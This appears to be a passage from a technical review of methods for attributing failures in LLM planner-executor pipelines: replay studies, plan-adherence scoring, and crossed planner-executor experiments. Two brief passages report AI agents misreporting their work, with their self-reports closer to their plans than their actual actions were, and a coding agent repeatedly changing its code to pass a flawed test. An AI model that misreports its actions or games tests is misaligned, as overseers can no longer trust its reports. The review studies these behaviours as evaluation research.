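*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reruns the actual pipeline. It first splits a failed run at each point where the orchestrator made a new plan, because each plan starts a fresh attempt that can fail for a different reason. For each attempt, a language model identifies a likely faulty step from the log and rewrites either the plan or an instruction to an executor. The pipeline then runs three times with each edit, restarting from a saved checkpoint.

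With Magentic-One, 17.6% of these replays succeeded on the Who&When questions and 27.5% on easier GAIA questions. With a MathChat team on GSMPlus, 49.0% succeeded. Ma and colleagues don't describe any replays without corrections, so the MASIF results are the best available guide to how many of these successes were luck. The GSMPlus figure is only slightly above the 42.1% that Huang and colleagues got without correcting anything, although the two studies replayed different runs from different points. For Magentic-One on GAIA, uncorrected replays succeeded only 2.7% of the time, so most of DoVer's gain there probably comes from the corrections.

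DoVer counts a guess about the faulty step as validated if at least two of the three replays succeed. If unedited replays succeed 42.1% of the time, a useless edit would pass this test 38% of the time. If they succeed only 2.7% of the time, it would pass about 0.2% of the time. Three replays may therefore be enough for a system that almost never recovers by itself, but not for one that often does.

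A successful edit also doesn't prove that the planner was at fault. DoVer changes only what the orchestrator writes, and a more explicit instruction can make up for a weak executor. "Find total revenue, which is not the same as product sales" might prevent the misreading in the revenue run, even if "find total revenue" was a good instruction.

Failed edits are ambiguous as well. Between 29% and 67% of the tests with Magentic-One were inconclusive, in many cases because the executor didn't follow the edited instruction. In one test, the instruction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but WebSurfer had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. Ma and colleagues then gave WebSurfer a scroll-to-bottom tool and better handling of PDFs, after which DoVer's edits solved three previously inconclusive cases. These failures seem to have needed repairs to both the planner's instructions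 and the executor, although the researchers don't report whether the new tools alone would have been enough.

### AgenTracer: rerunning to produce labels

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to make training data. A language model goes through a failed run from the first step, using the log, any error messages and the correct answer. At each step it proposes a small correction, and the system regenerates the later steps. The search stops at the first correction that leads to success, which becomes the label. Together with successful runs that the researchers broke on purpose, this produced over 2,000 labelled failures from six multi-agent systems.

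The pipeline does run again here, but with weaker controls. Pakhomov and Nijkamp relay an objection from another benchmark, Who&When Pro, that AgenTracer regenerates the whole run, so the steps before the correction can differ from the original. AgenTracer's published procedure also accepts a single successful replay as enough evidence and includes no replays without a correction for comparison, which puts the planner at a disadvantage. Suppose the only error in an eight-step run is the executor's misreading at step 5, and an unnecessary correction at any earlier step is followed by success 15% of the time. The search tries the four earlier steps first, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds by luck is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. If the planner took those steps, it gets blamed in almost half of such runs.

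The researchers used the labels to train a small model, AgenTracer-8B, which only reads logs. On Who&When, without being given the correct answers to the tasks, it identified the right agent in 63.8% of the Magentic-One logs and the right step in 20.7%. For the CaptainAgent logs, the figures were 63.7% and 37.3%. Its feedback also improved three multi-agent systems' later attempts by 4.8 to 14.2 points. These gains show that the labels are useful but not that they are accurate, because good advice can help a system even if it attributes the failure to the wrong agent.

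### EMFA: imagining the outcome

An analysis can be called *counterfactual* even if nothing was rerun. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* presents EMFA, which traces how errors spread through the log, picks up to four candidate steps, and asks a language model whether a small repair to each would have prevented the failure. The paper states that this is a model's assessment and that the environment is not replayed. If several repairs seem sufficient, EMFA applies written rules for assigning responsibility, for example when one agent wrote the plan and another followed it.

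EMFA identified the right agent in 74.1% of the Magentic-One logs and the right step in 32.8%. In the CaptainAgent logs, the figures were 66.7% and 50.0%. Its step scores are higher than AgenTracer-8B's, but both sets of scores measure agreement with the experts' untested labels. It is also unclear how much the imagined repairs contribute, because the researchers kept the counterfactual check in every version they tested. They did test EMFA without each of its two ways of finding candidates, and step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs fell to 1.7% without the tracing of errors.

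*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it reruns the later steps where the environment allows it and predicts them where it doesn't. Readers need to know which cases were rerun and which were predicted, because judgements made from a log can differ greatly from what a rerun shows. Shen and colleagues restarted coding runs from before and after each of 95 steps that four strong models had labelled as the first mistake. At 64 of those steps, the chance of success did not drop.

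### When either correction works, or only both do

The four sets of replays in the revenue example can show more than which component matters most. Here are two other patterns they might produce, again with invented numbers.

| Successes out of 20 | Nothing corrected | Plan corrected | Executor corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either correction is enough | 3 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| Both corrections are needed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 18 |

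The first pattern could arise from the ambiguous request for "revenue" described earlier. Either a clearer request or a better guess by the executor would have prevented the failure. Canale and Soulis describe a similar case in which an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Correcting either step fixes the run, and their score counts either one as a correct answer, while the decisive-error rule would count only step 5.

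Runs with several attempts also produce this pattern. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When labels and considered 14 uncertain, 9 of them because the run contained more than one attempt, each with its own possible error. Looking for a single faulty step makes little sense in such runs, and a developer can choose the easier repair. But the two effects shouldn't be added together, because each correction alone gains 14 successes in the table, while making both gains only 15, not 28. Shah makes the same point about double-counting and divides the credit with Shapley values, which a later section explains.

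In the second pattern, testing one correction at a time would make both components appear faultless. This happens in the original revenue run if the misreading stays fixed. It may also explain why some failures go undiagnosed. In Canale and Soulis's test, for 5 of the 62 failed runs, none of the 13 models found a single action that rescued the run. If neither correction has an effect alone, an evaluator should therefore try both together before looking for a third cause.

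### When the correction gives away the answer

A correction can succeed because it contains the solution. If the new plan includes "convert the figures to dollars, which will show that the German firm grew most", the run will succeed whatever the original error was. Subtler leaks are more likely in practice. A plan that includes "use total revenue of 530 million euros" corrects the planner's step but also supplies a figure the executor should have found itself. If the executor misread that figure in the original run, its error will be wrongly attributed to the planner.

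AgenTracer's instructions forbid the correcting model from supplying the complete solution, but the model has seen the correct answer and may still hint at it. Canale and Soulis use a stricter safeguard. A diagnosis can replace only one action, the system deletes explanatory text and shortens other text, and the agent sees only the result. This safeguard suits tool calls better than plans, which are made of text. For a plan, the evaluator can have someone who hasn't seen the answer write the correction, using only what the planner knew at the time.

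Another check is to insert the same hint at an unrelated step. If the run succeeds just as often, the success comes from the hint's content, and the step originally corrected probably didn't cause the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that REFLECT, a method that inserts repair messages into recorded conversations, includes this wrong-step control. Luan and colleagues' comparison is less informative because their interventions at random steps came without the diagnostic hint. Targeted repairs rescued 20.2% of 536 failures and the random interventions rescued only 3.7%, but that gap reflects both the choice of step and the advice.

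Shen and colleagues avoid corrections. They restart a failed run from many of its steps, changing nothing, and estimate *V*ₜ, the chance of success after step *t*. The loss at a step is *V*ₜ₋₁ − *V*ₜ, and dividing it by the chance of success at the start gives that step's share of the failure. Suppose the revenue task has a 60% chance of success at the start, 15% after the planner writes its plan and zero after the executor misreads the table. The planner's share is then 45/60, or 75%, and the executor's is 25%.

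This method has two drawbacks. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 restarts per failed run. The method also compares each step with what the agents usually do, so it can't detect a habitual error. If an executor misreads every table, the chance of success is near zero from the start and barely drops when the executor misreads a particular table. Only 21 of Shen and colleagues' 150 tasks had a success rate in the middle range that made the failed runs informative.

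### When the planner would have recovered anyway

An executor's error that looks serious in the log of a failed run may have made little difference. Huang and colleagues found at least one local error in 54.3% of successful runs. Agents corrected about a fifth of all errors themselves, and an orchestrator or other manager intervened after about a tenth.

To measure this in the revenue run, the evaluator can keep "480 million (product sales)" as the executor's result, give the planner a sound plan, and rerun only the later steps. Suppose the planner notices the label and asks again in 12 of 20 replays, all of which succeed, while 18 of 20 succeed when the executor's figure is right from the start. The executor's error then accounts for 6 lost successes in 20, not 18. In the recorded run, the planner missed something it usually catches. Whether the planner is at fault depends on the duties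 the evaluator wrote down beforehand, but the replays show that a perfect executor would prevent fewer failures than a developer would expect from the log.

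## Scoring the plan and its execution separately

Replay requires many reruns to diagnose a single failed run. A developer with a benchmark of several hundred tasks can instead score each plan on its own, then score how closely the executor followed it. Comparing both scores with the outcomes shows roughly how many failures began with a bad plan and how many came from poor execution of a good one.

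### Quality, adherence and order

Plan quality is whether the plan would accomplish the task if someone carried it out correctly. Plan adherence is the share of the plan's steps that the executor completed. Order faithfulness is whether it completed them in the plan's order.

Evaluators usually use language-model judges for the first two scores. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of judges that score each aspect of a run from 0 to 3, and Oota and colleagues adapted two of them. Their quality judge sees only the goal, the available tools and the first written plan, so the outcome can't influence it. A 3 means the plan is feasible and has the necessary steps in a logical order, and a 0 means it doesn't address the goal or can't be carried out. The revenue plan without a currency conversion would probably get a 1, the score for plans with substantial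 omissions.

The adherence judge sees the plan and the log. It counts a step as done only if an action or result in the log shows it, and it ignores whether the run succeeded. If the planner revised the plan during the run, the judge uses the revised version. An agent's own summary is poor evidence of what it did. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), agents abandoned about a quarter of the steps they had stated, and in those cases their reports were closer to the plan than their actions were.

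For order, Oota and colleagues use a program that tries to match every step to an action. A run passes only if all the steps match in the declared order, although other actions may come in between. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, give partial credit instead. If a plan has *m* phases, their three scores are

coverage = (planned phases that appear in the log) / *m*

order = *L* / *m*

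fidelity = *m* / (distinct phases in the plan or the log),

where *L* is the largest number of phases whose first appearances are in the right order. The overall score is the cube root of the product.

Suppose the revenue plan has four phases: find the figures, convert them to dollars, compute growth and rank the firms. The executor finds the figures, computes growth, converts the figures, looks up a press release that isn't in the plan, and ranks the firms without recomputing growth. Coverage is 4/4. Order is 3/4 because the executor computes growth before converting the figures, and fidelity is 4/5 because of the press release. The overall score is (1 × 0.75 × 0.8)^(1/3), or 0.84. This score is respectable, and an adherence judge would find every step completed, but the answer is wrong because the growth rates are still based on local currency. The stricter pass-or-fail check would have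 caught this error.

### How far to trust a plan score

Plan quality is the hardest of these to score. When Jia and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same logs, the adherence judge's scores were fairly consistent (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement) and the quality judge's were less so (0.63). The quality judge's scores also correlated less strongly with a human annotator's (0.67, compared with 0.92 for the adherence judge). More detailed criteria in the quality judge's prompt raised its alpha to 0.81, but greater consistency doesn't show that its scores are correct.

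A plan can read well and still depend on something the judge cannot check, such as where an object is. In the household tasks that Oota and colleagues used, the correlation between judged plan quality and success ranged from −0.06 to 0.18. This may be partly because most plans scored close to the maximum, which left little variation to correlate. Even so, an evaluator who picked the best planning method by its plan scores would often have picked the wrong one. With DeepSeek-V4, the method with the lowest average score had the highest success rate.

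Comparing each plan with a reference plan avoids this problem but creates another, because a task can have several valid plans. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which tests navigation agents, measures planning error by how far the agent's planned route differs from an expert model's route. An equally good route through another corridor would presumably count as an error. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows for alternative plans. Its judge has a reference solution for each of 4,209 test cases but is told not to penalize a different plan if it is feasible and respects the constraints. The benchmark also includes tasks that are impossible because a necessary tool is missing, like the scanned German report that no executor could read. GPT-5 declined 75% of these tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 16%, though both models are more than a year old.

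A simulator can replace the judge in some settings. *OrchBench* (Ren, He et al., 2026) gives the planner a task that is already divided into subtasks. The planner assigns the subtasks to agents and decides how much of each result to pass on, and a program estimates the quality, time and cost without running any executor. Across six models, the simulated scores correlated at 0.82 with the quality of real runs in Claude Code. Six is very few, and leaving out one model at a time gives correlations from 0.42 to 0.95. The method also couldn't detect a missing currency conversion, because the planner doesn't choose the subtasks.

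### Reading the scores together

The table below divides 100 invented runs of the revenue task by whether the plan was good and whether the executor followed it.

| | Plan followed | Plan not followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Good plan** | 40 runs, 34 succeed | 25 runs, 10 succeed |
| **Bad plan** | 20 runs, 2 succeed | 15 runs, 5 succeed |

Six runs failed although the executor followed a plan that the quality judge rated as good. The executor probably did a step incorrectly, as when it misread the German table. Adherence doesn't capture such errors because it measures only whether the executor did each step. The judge may also have missed a flaw in the plan.

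When the executor abandons a good plan and the run fails, as in 15 runs here, the executor is the first place to look for the error. But abandoning the plan may have been justified, for example if a website it relied on was down. In that case the planner should have revised the plan, provided it received a report of the problem.

The 18 failures in which the executor followed a bad plan count as planner errors. In tests of *OntoPlan* (2026), a planning system for robots, every action in the plans it returned was possible when its turn came, but 17 of 150 tasks still failed. In 13 of them the system had picked the wrong object or place, and in 2 it had left out part of the goal. A check of only whether the steps can run would have passed these plans. *SIMMER* (2026) therefore counts latent failures separately from those that stop a plan immediately. When GPT-5.4 had to keep track of the state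 of the world, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but latent failures stayed at about 1.1.

In ten runs, the plan was bad, the executor departed from it, and the run failed. The scores don't show how much the planner and executor each contributed to these failures, since the departure may have been a failed attempt to fix the plan or a second mistake. Replaying a sample of these runs with the plan corrected would help.

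Seven runs succeeded despite a bad plan. In the two where the executor followed the plan, perhaps exchange rates hadn't changed, or the judge was wrong to mark the plan down. In the other five, the executor may have noticed that the currencies differed and converted them unprompted. Someone who reads only failed logs would miss these seven plans and count only 28 of the 35 bad ones.

Making executors follow good plans would not necessarily raise success from 40% to 85%, the rates in the top row, because executors don't leave their plans at random. If they do so mostly on hard tasks, those runs would have failed more often anyway, and the difference between the two rates overstates the benefit of following the plan. The bias can also run the other way. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini often skipped a planned step on easy programming tasks and followed the plan more closely on hard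 ones, so its failed runs, if anything, matched the plan slightly better than its successful ones.

Two counts suggest that departures from plans are more common than bad plans. Of the 281 annotated errors in Jia and colleagues' test set, 65 were failures to follow the plan and only 14 were problems with the plan itself. Of the user complaints that *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies, 11.5% describe an agent straying from the expected course and 1.8% describe a bad plan. But both counts include only errors that people noticed, and a step missing from the plan is harder to notice than a planned step the agent skipped.

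### Whether executors keep to the plan

Oota and colleagues tried to separate the choice of plan from its execution by running the same tasks under three conditions. In the first, the model works without an explicit plan in a loop called ReAct, where it reasons, takes one action, looks at the result and repeats. In the second, the model writes a plan first, and the same loop receives the plan as text but isn't required to follow it. In the third, the model names one of four planning modes, and a program sends the task to an executor built for that mode.

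A *predefined* plan stays fixed throughout. With a *sequential* plan, the system revises the remaining steps after each result. With a *hierarchical* plan, an orchestrator splits the task into subgoals and hands them to workers. In *search* mode, the system writes several plans, carries out each from a fresh start and has a judge pick the best attempt.

The researchers tested three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home), Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites), and SWE-bench Verified. They ran everything three times.

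The 12–68% range in the first section comes from the second condition. The paper's headline range, 22–45%, is narrower because it leaves out WebArena and the lowest result, Gemma's on SWE-bench. On ALFWorld, pass rates fell sharply with plan length, from 37–50% for plans of four or five steps to 5–21% for six or seven steps and almost zero for longer plans.

These percentages depend on a rather uncertain measurement. Two people who checked 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71, for a kappa of 0.35, and the program agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. The measurement itself also causes part of the drop with length, because a longer plan has more steps that could fail to match.

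The next table gives the success rates for DeepSeek-V4.

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan given as text | Mode the model chose, matching executor | Best single mode for every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |

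Better execution of the same plan explains only part of the paper's most striking result, the rise in success rate from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld. The 0.92 comes from using search on every task, and the researchers could identify search as the best of the four modes only after trying them all. When the model chose the mode itself, the success rate was 0.72. Search also makes about three attempts per task, but extra attempts alone don't account for the gain, since three unplanned attempts with the same judge reached only 0.53, and hierarchical mode reached 0.84 without competing attempts.

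Comparing sequential mode with the plan given as text comes closer to isolating execution. When the plan was given as text, DeepSeek-V4 declared a sequential plan for at least 107 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks. The quality judge gave the plans in both conditions the same average score, 2.84 out of 3, but the success rate was 48% with the general-purpose executor and about 64% with the sequential one. The 16-point gap therefore probably arose after the first plan was written. It still can't be attributed to the executor alone, because the sequential system also replans after each step.

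### Forced dispatch

If a run fails in the third condition, the model may have chosen the wrong mode, or the task may have been too hard in any mode. To tell these apart, Oota and colleagues ignored the model's choice and ran every mode on every task, which they call forced dispatch. The results form a matrix in which *m*(*i*, *p*) is 1 if mode *p* solves task *i* and 0 if it doesn't. With *N* tasks, the success rate of mode *p* is

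*S*(*p*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *m*(*i*, *p*).

The best fixed mode is the one with the highest *S*(*p*), and its success rate is *S*\*. The per-task ceiling is the success rate of someone who always picks a mode that works, if there is one:

*C* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxₚ *m*(*i*, *p*).

The headroom, *H* = *C* − *S*\*, is the most that choosing a mode for each task could gain over using the single best mode for every task. Here is an invented matrix with four tasks and two modes.

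| Task | Sequential | Hierarchical | Either mode | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | Hierarchical |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | Sequential |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | Sequential |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | Hierarchical |
| Success rate | 25% | 50% | 75% | 50% |

Always using hierarchical mode, the best fixed choice, gives a 50% success rate. Choosing the best mode for each task would give 75%, so the headroom is 25 points. The model fails on B because it chose the wrong mode, and on D because every mode fails there. Its success rate is also 50%, but that is better than the 37.5% it would have averaged by using each mode twice and assigning them to tasks at random.

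The ceiling can overstate the headroom because it gives each task several chances. Suppose four modes each independently have a 50% chance of solving any task. At least one mode will succeed on about 94% of tasks, so the headroom appears to be 44 points even though the choice of mode makes no difference.

Oota and colleagues checked for this by running the best fixed mode three times. With Gemma on ALFWorld, the best mode solved 60% of tasks in one try and 81% in three, compared with a ceiling of 84%. In every pairing of model and benchmark that they checked, task success after three tries was within three points of the ceiling. The models' own choices of mode did no better than the same choices shuffled among the tasks.

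Picking the wrong mode for a task therefore explains few of the failures in this study. But each mode has its own way of writing plans as well as its own executor, so a failure on task D could still come from either the plan or the executor.

### Changing the plan and keeping the executor

An evaluator can isolate the plan's effect more directly by keeping the executor the same and varying only the plan. Zambrano and colleagues did this with four plan formats: a list of subgoals, a checklist of requirements, pseudocode and a prose narrative. The planner sampled with some randomness, while the executor ran at temperature 0, so most of the variation between runs should come from the plans.

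They ran each task five times and split the success rate into two factors. The achievement rate is the share of tasks solved at least once, and consistency is the share of successful runs among those tasks:

success rate = achievement rate × consistency.

With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the list and the narrative each solved 8 of the 158 tasks (5.1%) at least once. The narrative was more consistent, at 75% compared with 42% for the list, which gives success rates of 3.8% and 2.1%. With Qwen 2.5-VL in both roles, the checklist did best. A plan's quality therefore seems to depend partly on which model reads it, although differences based on about eight tasks could easily be due to chance.

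The researchers overstate the effect of planning by crediting it for every success in these experiments. Their reason is that agents without a plan had failed each task 25 times out of 25. But a task with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail 25 times in a row 78% of the time, so a few later successes would be expected without any planning.

Sun and colleagues used a similar design to test whether better plan scores lead to better results. A judge criticized a draft plan, the model revised it, and the same executor carried out both versions. On τ²-bench, a test for conversational agents, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans judged correct rose from 43.0% to 83.5%, while the model's average reward rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. Results improved for all three models on both benchmarks, so the plan scores measure something useful. But many of the remaining failures may come from execution,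 or the revisions may have satisfied the judge's criteria more than they helped the executor.

Plans can also do harm. Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent under eight plan settings and found that an incomplete plan could hurt more than no plan at all. With DeepSeek-R1, deleting the instruction to reproduce the bug was followed by badly formatted tool calls in 349 cases. Someone reading those logs would blame the executor for its formatting, although the only thing the researchers had changed was the plan. (Changing which model writes the plan is a separate experiment, which the next section covers.)

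### Giving the executor a plan that works

If an executor fails with a plan that is known to work, the plan can't be the cause. The success rate with known-good plans, *K*, is therefore the limit on what better planning alone can achieve. If the pipeline's normal success rate is *S*, better planning could add about *K* − *S*, and the remaining 1 − *K* of runs would still fail.

*Alpha* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, compared a scripted planner with a language model in 75 matched pairs of runs. The scripted planner succeeded in 64% and the language model in 44%. The entire gap came from 15 pairs in which the researchers had deliberately corrupted the planner's output. In the other 60 pairs, the two planners succeeded and failed on the same tasks, each with a success rate of 55%. Better planning would not have helped in those pairs, and the failures in the remaining 45% of runs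 had to come from perception, movement or the physical conditions. Since the researchers chose which faults to introduce, the percentages don't show how often each kind of fault occurs in normal use.

A known-good plan may still not suit the executor, a concern raised in the first section about human-written plans. *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark of office software tasks, gives agents human demonstrations that are correct but sometimes roundabout, and agents working without them occasionally found shortcuts. When the plan doesn't suit the executor, *K* is too low, and the evaluator will blame the executor for failures that a better-suited plan would have prevented. If the plan gives away part of the answer, as with corrections in replays, *K* is too high and the executor gets too little of the blame.

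### When leaving the plan is right

A low adherence score indicates executor error only if the plan was worth following. When Liu and colleagues told coding agents to fix a bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small often reproduced it first anyway, as programmers usually do. Each of the four models also had between 4 and 16 problems that it solved reliably only without a plan. In the cases the researchers inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write an incorrect test for the bug, and the model kept changing its code to pass that test. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* likewise found that people were no more likely to step in later when an agent had dropped steps from its plan.

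An evaluator can allow for this by reporting adherence separately for good and bad plans. Evaluators can also count only the steps that were still necessary, as Oota and colleagues did on Mind2Web. If the German firm also publishes its accounts in dollars, an executor that finds them can skip the conversion, and this shouldn't lower its adherence score.

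## Crossing planners with executors

An evaluator can run every planner with every executor on the same tasks, several times each, which statisticians call a crossed, or factorial, design. The results show whether a better planner helps one executor as much as another, and whether replacing the executor would help more than replacing the planner. Testing several plans with one executor shows only how much planning matters for that executor.

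The smallest version has two planners and two executors, which makes four pairings. The reference components are usually the ones in the current pipeline, and the others are candidates to replace them. Prompts, tools, step limits and the handoff format stay the same in all four pairings. The evaluator should mix the order of runs, because websites and hosted models change from week to week.

If the planner receives descriptions of its executors, the evaluator has to update them when swapping in a new executor. Otherwise the planner will write plans for the old executor, and the new one may look worse than it is.

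### A worked example

Suppose each pairing makes 200 runs on questions like the revenue task. The success rates are invented.

| | Reference executor | Better executor |
|---|---|---|
| Reference planner | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Better planner | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The better planner adds 0.20 with the reference executor and 0.40 with the better executor. The planner effect is the average of the two:

[(0.50 − 0.30) + (0.80 − 0.40)] / 2 = 0.30.

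The executor effect is the same calculation across the rows:

[(0.40 − 0.30) + (0.80 − 0.50)] / 2 = 0.20.

The interaction is how much more the better planner adds when the executor is better too:

(0.80 − 0.40) − (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.20.

If all the runs are independent, a success rate *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/200. The four variances add up to 0.0043, so the interaction has a standard error of √0.0043, or 0.066. The planner and executor effects each have a standard error half as large, 0.033, because each is the average of two differences. The 95% intervals are roughly 0.24 to 0.36 for the planner, 0.14 to 0.26 for the executor and 0.07 to 0.33 for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the other two effects would take four times as many runs.

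The planner seems to matter only slightly more than the executor here. Subtracting the executor effect from the planner effect cancels the 0.30 and the 0.80 and leaves 0.50 − 0.40, so the comparison depends entirely on the two mixed pairings. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about 0.00 to 0.20. The same arithmetic applies to the first section's example of two models that succeeded about equally often when they swapped roles. That result means that changing from one model to the other made about the same difference in either role, not that the two models plan equally well.

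### What the interaction means for blame

The reference pairing's success rate is 50 percentage points lower than the best pairing's. If a developer replaces the planner first, the new planner recovers 20 of those points and the new executor then recovers 30. If the developer replaces the executor first, the new executor recovers 10 points and the new planner then recovers 40. The reference planner therefore accounts for 40% of the gap in one order and 80% in the other. The planner effect of 0.30 is the average over the two orders, which is also the planner's Shapley value, the subject of the next section.

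The better planner raises the success rate by 0.20 for a developer who keeps the reference executor and by 0.40 for one who already has the better executor. No developer would gain the average of 0.30, so an evaluator should report all four success rates along with the averages.

A positive interaction means the improvements depend on each other, as in the replays that succeeded only with both corrections. A negative interaction means one improvement makes the other less necessary, as when either correction alone was enough.

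A positive interaction can appear even when a planner and executor aren't especially well matched. The first section's formula, in which planning and execution succeed independently and a run needs both, produces one. From the other three cells, that formula predicts 0.50 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.67 for the best pairing, which is already an interaction of 0.07. The observed 0.80 is 1.2 times the prediction, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.9 to 1.6, which includes 1. The table is good evidence that the pipeline needs both improvements, but not that these two components suit each other especially well.

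### Percentage points or log-odds

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. The log-odds of a success rate *p* are ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which gives −0.847, 0, −0.405 and 1.386 for rates of 0.30, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.80. The interaction on this scale is

(1.386 + 0.405) − (0 + 0.847) = 0.944.

The better planner multiplies the odds of success by 2.3 with the reference executor and by 6 with the better executor.

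The interaction can even have opposite signs on the two scales. Suppose the four rates were 0.80, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.96. The interaction would be −0.04 in probability, because little room is left for improvement, but +0.17 in log-odds. Probabilities are more useful for deciding what to buy, since they show how many more runs would succeed after a change. Log-odds work better in a model that covers tasks of very different difficulty, because the model can't predict a success rate above 100%.

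### Why every pairing should get the same tasks

If each pairing gets its own tasks, one pairing may look better because its tasks happened to be easier. Suppose the 200 runs per pairing are 50 tasks with four runs each, and success rates vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of the planner effect is 0.041 if each pairing gets a different set of 50 tasks. It falls to 0.030 if all four pairings get the same 50 tasks, provided that a hard task lowers every pairing's success rate equally.

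That condition rarely holds exactly. A better planner may help a lot on questions that involve several currencies and not at all on the rest, so the result still depends on which tasks the evaluator chose. Running one task four times also gives less information than running four tasks once each.

*DSABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that query several databases, accounts for the choice of tasks by resampling whole tasks. It draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps each task's results for all the matched configurations together, recalculates the effect, and repeats this 5,000 times. The spread of the 5,000 estimates shows how much the effect depends on which tasks were chosen, but not how much it would change if someone reran the agents. Measuring that requires repeated runs.

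Intervals calculated in this way can be wide. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) measures the effect of planning across 265 matched cells, but these come from only 23 tasks. A Qwen model scored 17 points higher when it wrote its own plan than in a sham condition, with an interval from 7 to 27.

### Many planners, executors and tasks

With more than a few components, calculating effects by hand becomes awkward, and a mixed-effects model can estimate them all together. Let *P* be the probability that planner *i* and executor *j* complete task *k*. A suitable model is

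ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ + *t*ₖ + *u*ᵢₖ + *v*ⱼₖ.

Here μ is the overall level, αᵢ is the effect of planner *i*, βⱼ is the effect of executor *j*, γᵢⱼ is their interaction, and *t*ₖ is the easiness of task *k*. The last two terms allow for planner *i* and executor *j* each being unusually good or bad at task *k*.

The model is "mixed" because it has both fixed and random effects. The evaluator wants to know about particular planners and executors, so α and β are fixed effects, which the model estimates individually. The tasks are a sample of those users might bring, so *t*, *u* and *v* are random effects. The model assumes that each set of random effects comes from a normal distribution around zero and estimates its spread. With many pairings, γ can be random too. The model then pulls the estimate for a pairing with few runs towards zero, so that 20 lucky runs don't make the pairing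 look much better than it is.

Software output for these models is easy to misread. Many programs set the reference components' effects to zero by default, so α is the planner's effect *with the reference executor only*. For the table above, that effect is 0.85, while the average over both executors is 1.32.

Published studies mostly use simpler statistical models. *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems* (2026) fits a fixed-effects model with an interaction between the language model and the operating mode, using summary results for 48 combinations. Such an analysis can show which factors mattered in the experiment, which is the paper's stated aim, but not whether the results would hold for new tasks.

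*EO-Agents* (2026) describes a pipeline in which three agents filter, generate and judge research hypotheses. It tests GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all eight combinations across the three roles, then calculates the share of the variation in scores that each role accounts for. Rotating the same models through every role is a good idea, because otherwise a strong model that always plans will make planning look important. But these shares depend on which models the evaluator picked. If the two models planned equally well, the planner's share would be close to zero, even if the pipeline relied heavily on planning.

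A regression can also use measured properties of the models instead of their names, so it can make predictions for untested systems. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) does this for 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with predictors such as the base model's general capability and the numbers of agents and tools. An evaluator could enter planner capability and executor capability as separate predictors.

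The number of runs grows quickly. *OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) crossed five orchestrator models with five specialist models for managing energy use in buildings. With 53 test cases and three operating modes, that took 3,975 runs. Because each combination was run only once, the results can't show whether a pairing failed a case because it was unsuited to the case or by chance. An evaluator with a smaller budget might do better with fewer models and more repeats. They could also leave out some pairings and estimate their results with the statistical model. Logs from ordinary use also lack some pairings, a problem covered in a later section.

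### PEAR: weak planners and weak executors

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark mainly for studying attacks on planner-executor systems, but also measures how well the systems do ordinary work. The 84 ordinary tasks involve bank payments, Slack messages, travel bookings, and office email and calendars. The study tested 23 planner-executor pairings of models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families and repeated each experiment five times.

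They conclude that a weak planner lowers performance more than a weak executor. Three pairs of models appear in all four combinations, so the effects can be calculated as in the worked example. In the table, R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, counts as the stronger of the DeepSeek pair.

| Stronger and weaker model | Both weaker | Stronger planner only | Stronger executor only | Both stronger | Planner effect | Executor effect | Interaction |
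|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano | 57.7% | 71.8% | 48.7% | 70.2% | +17.8 | −5.3 | +7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash | 29.6% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 64.4% | +20.9 | +13.9 | +19.3 |
| DeepSeek R1, V3 | 76.2% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 79.0% | −0.2 | +3.0 | +2.0 |

The GPT results strongly support the conclusion. The planner mattered a great deal, and the stronger executor even seemed to hurt performance somewhat when paired with the weak planner. This may be because executors were told to carry out the steps exactly in order, and a more capable executor follows a bad plan more faithfully.

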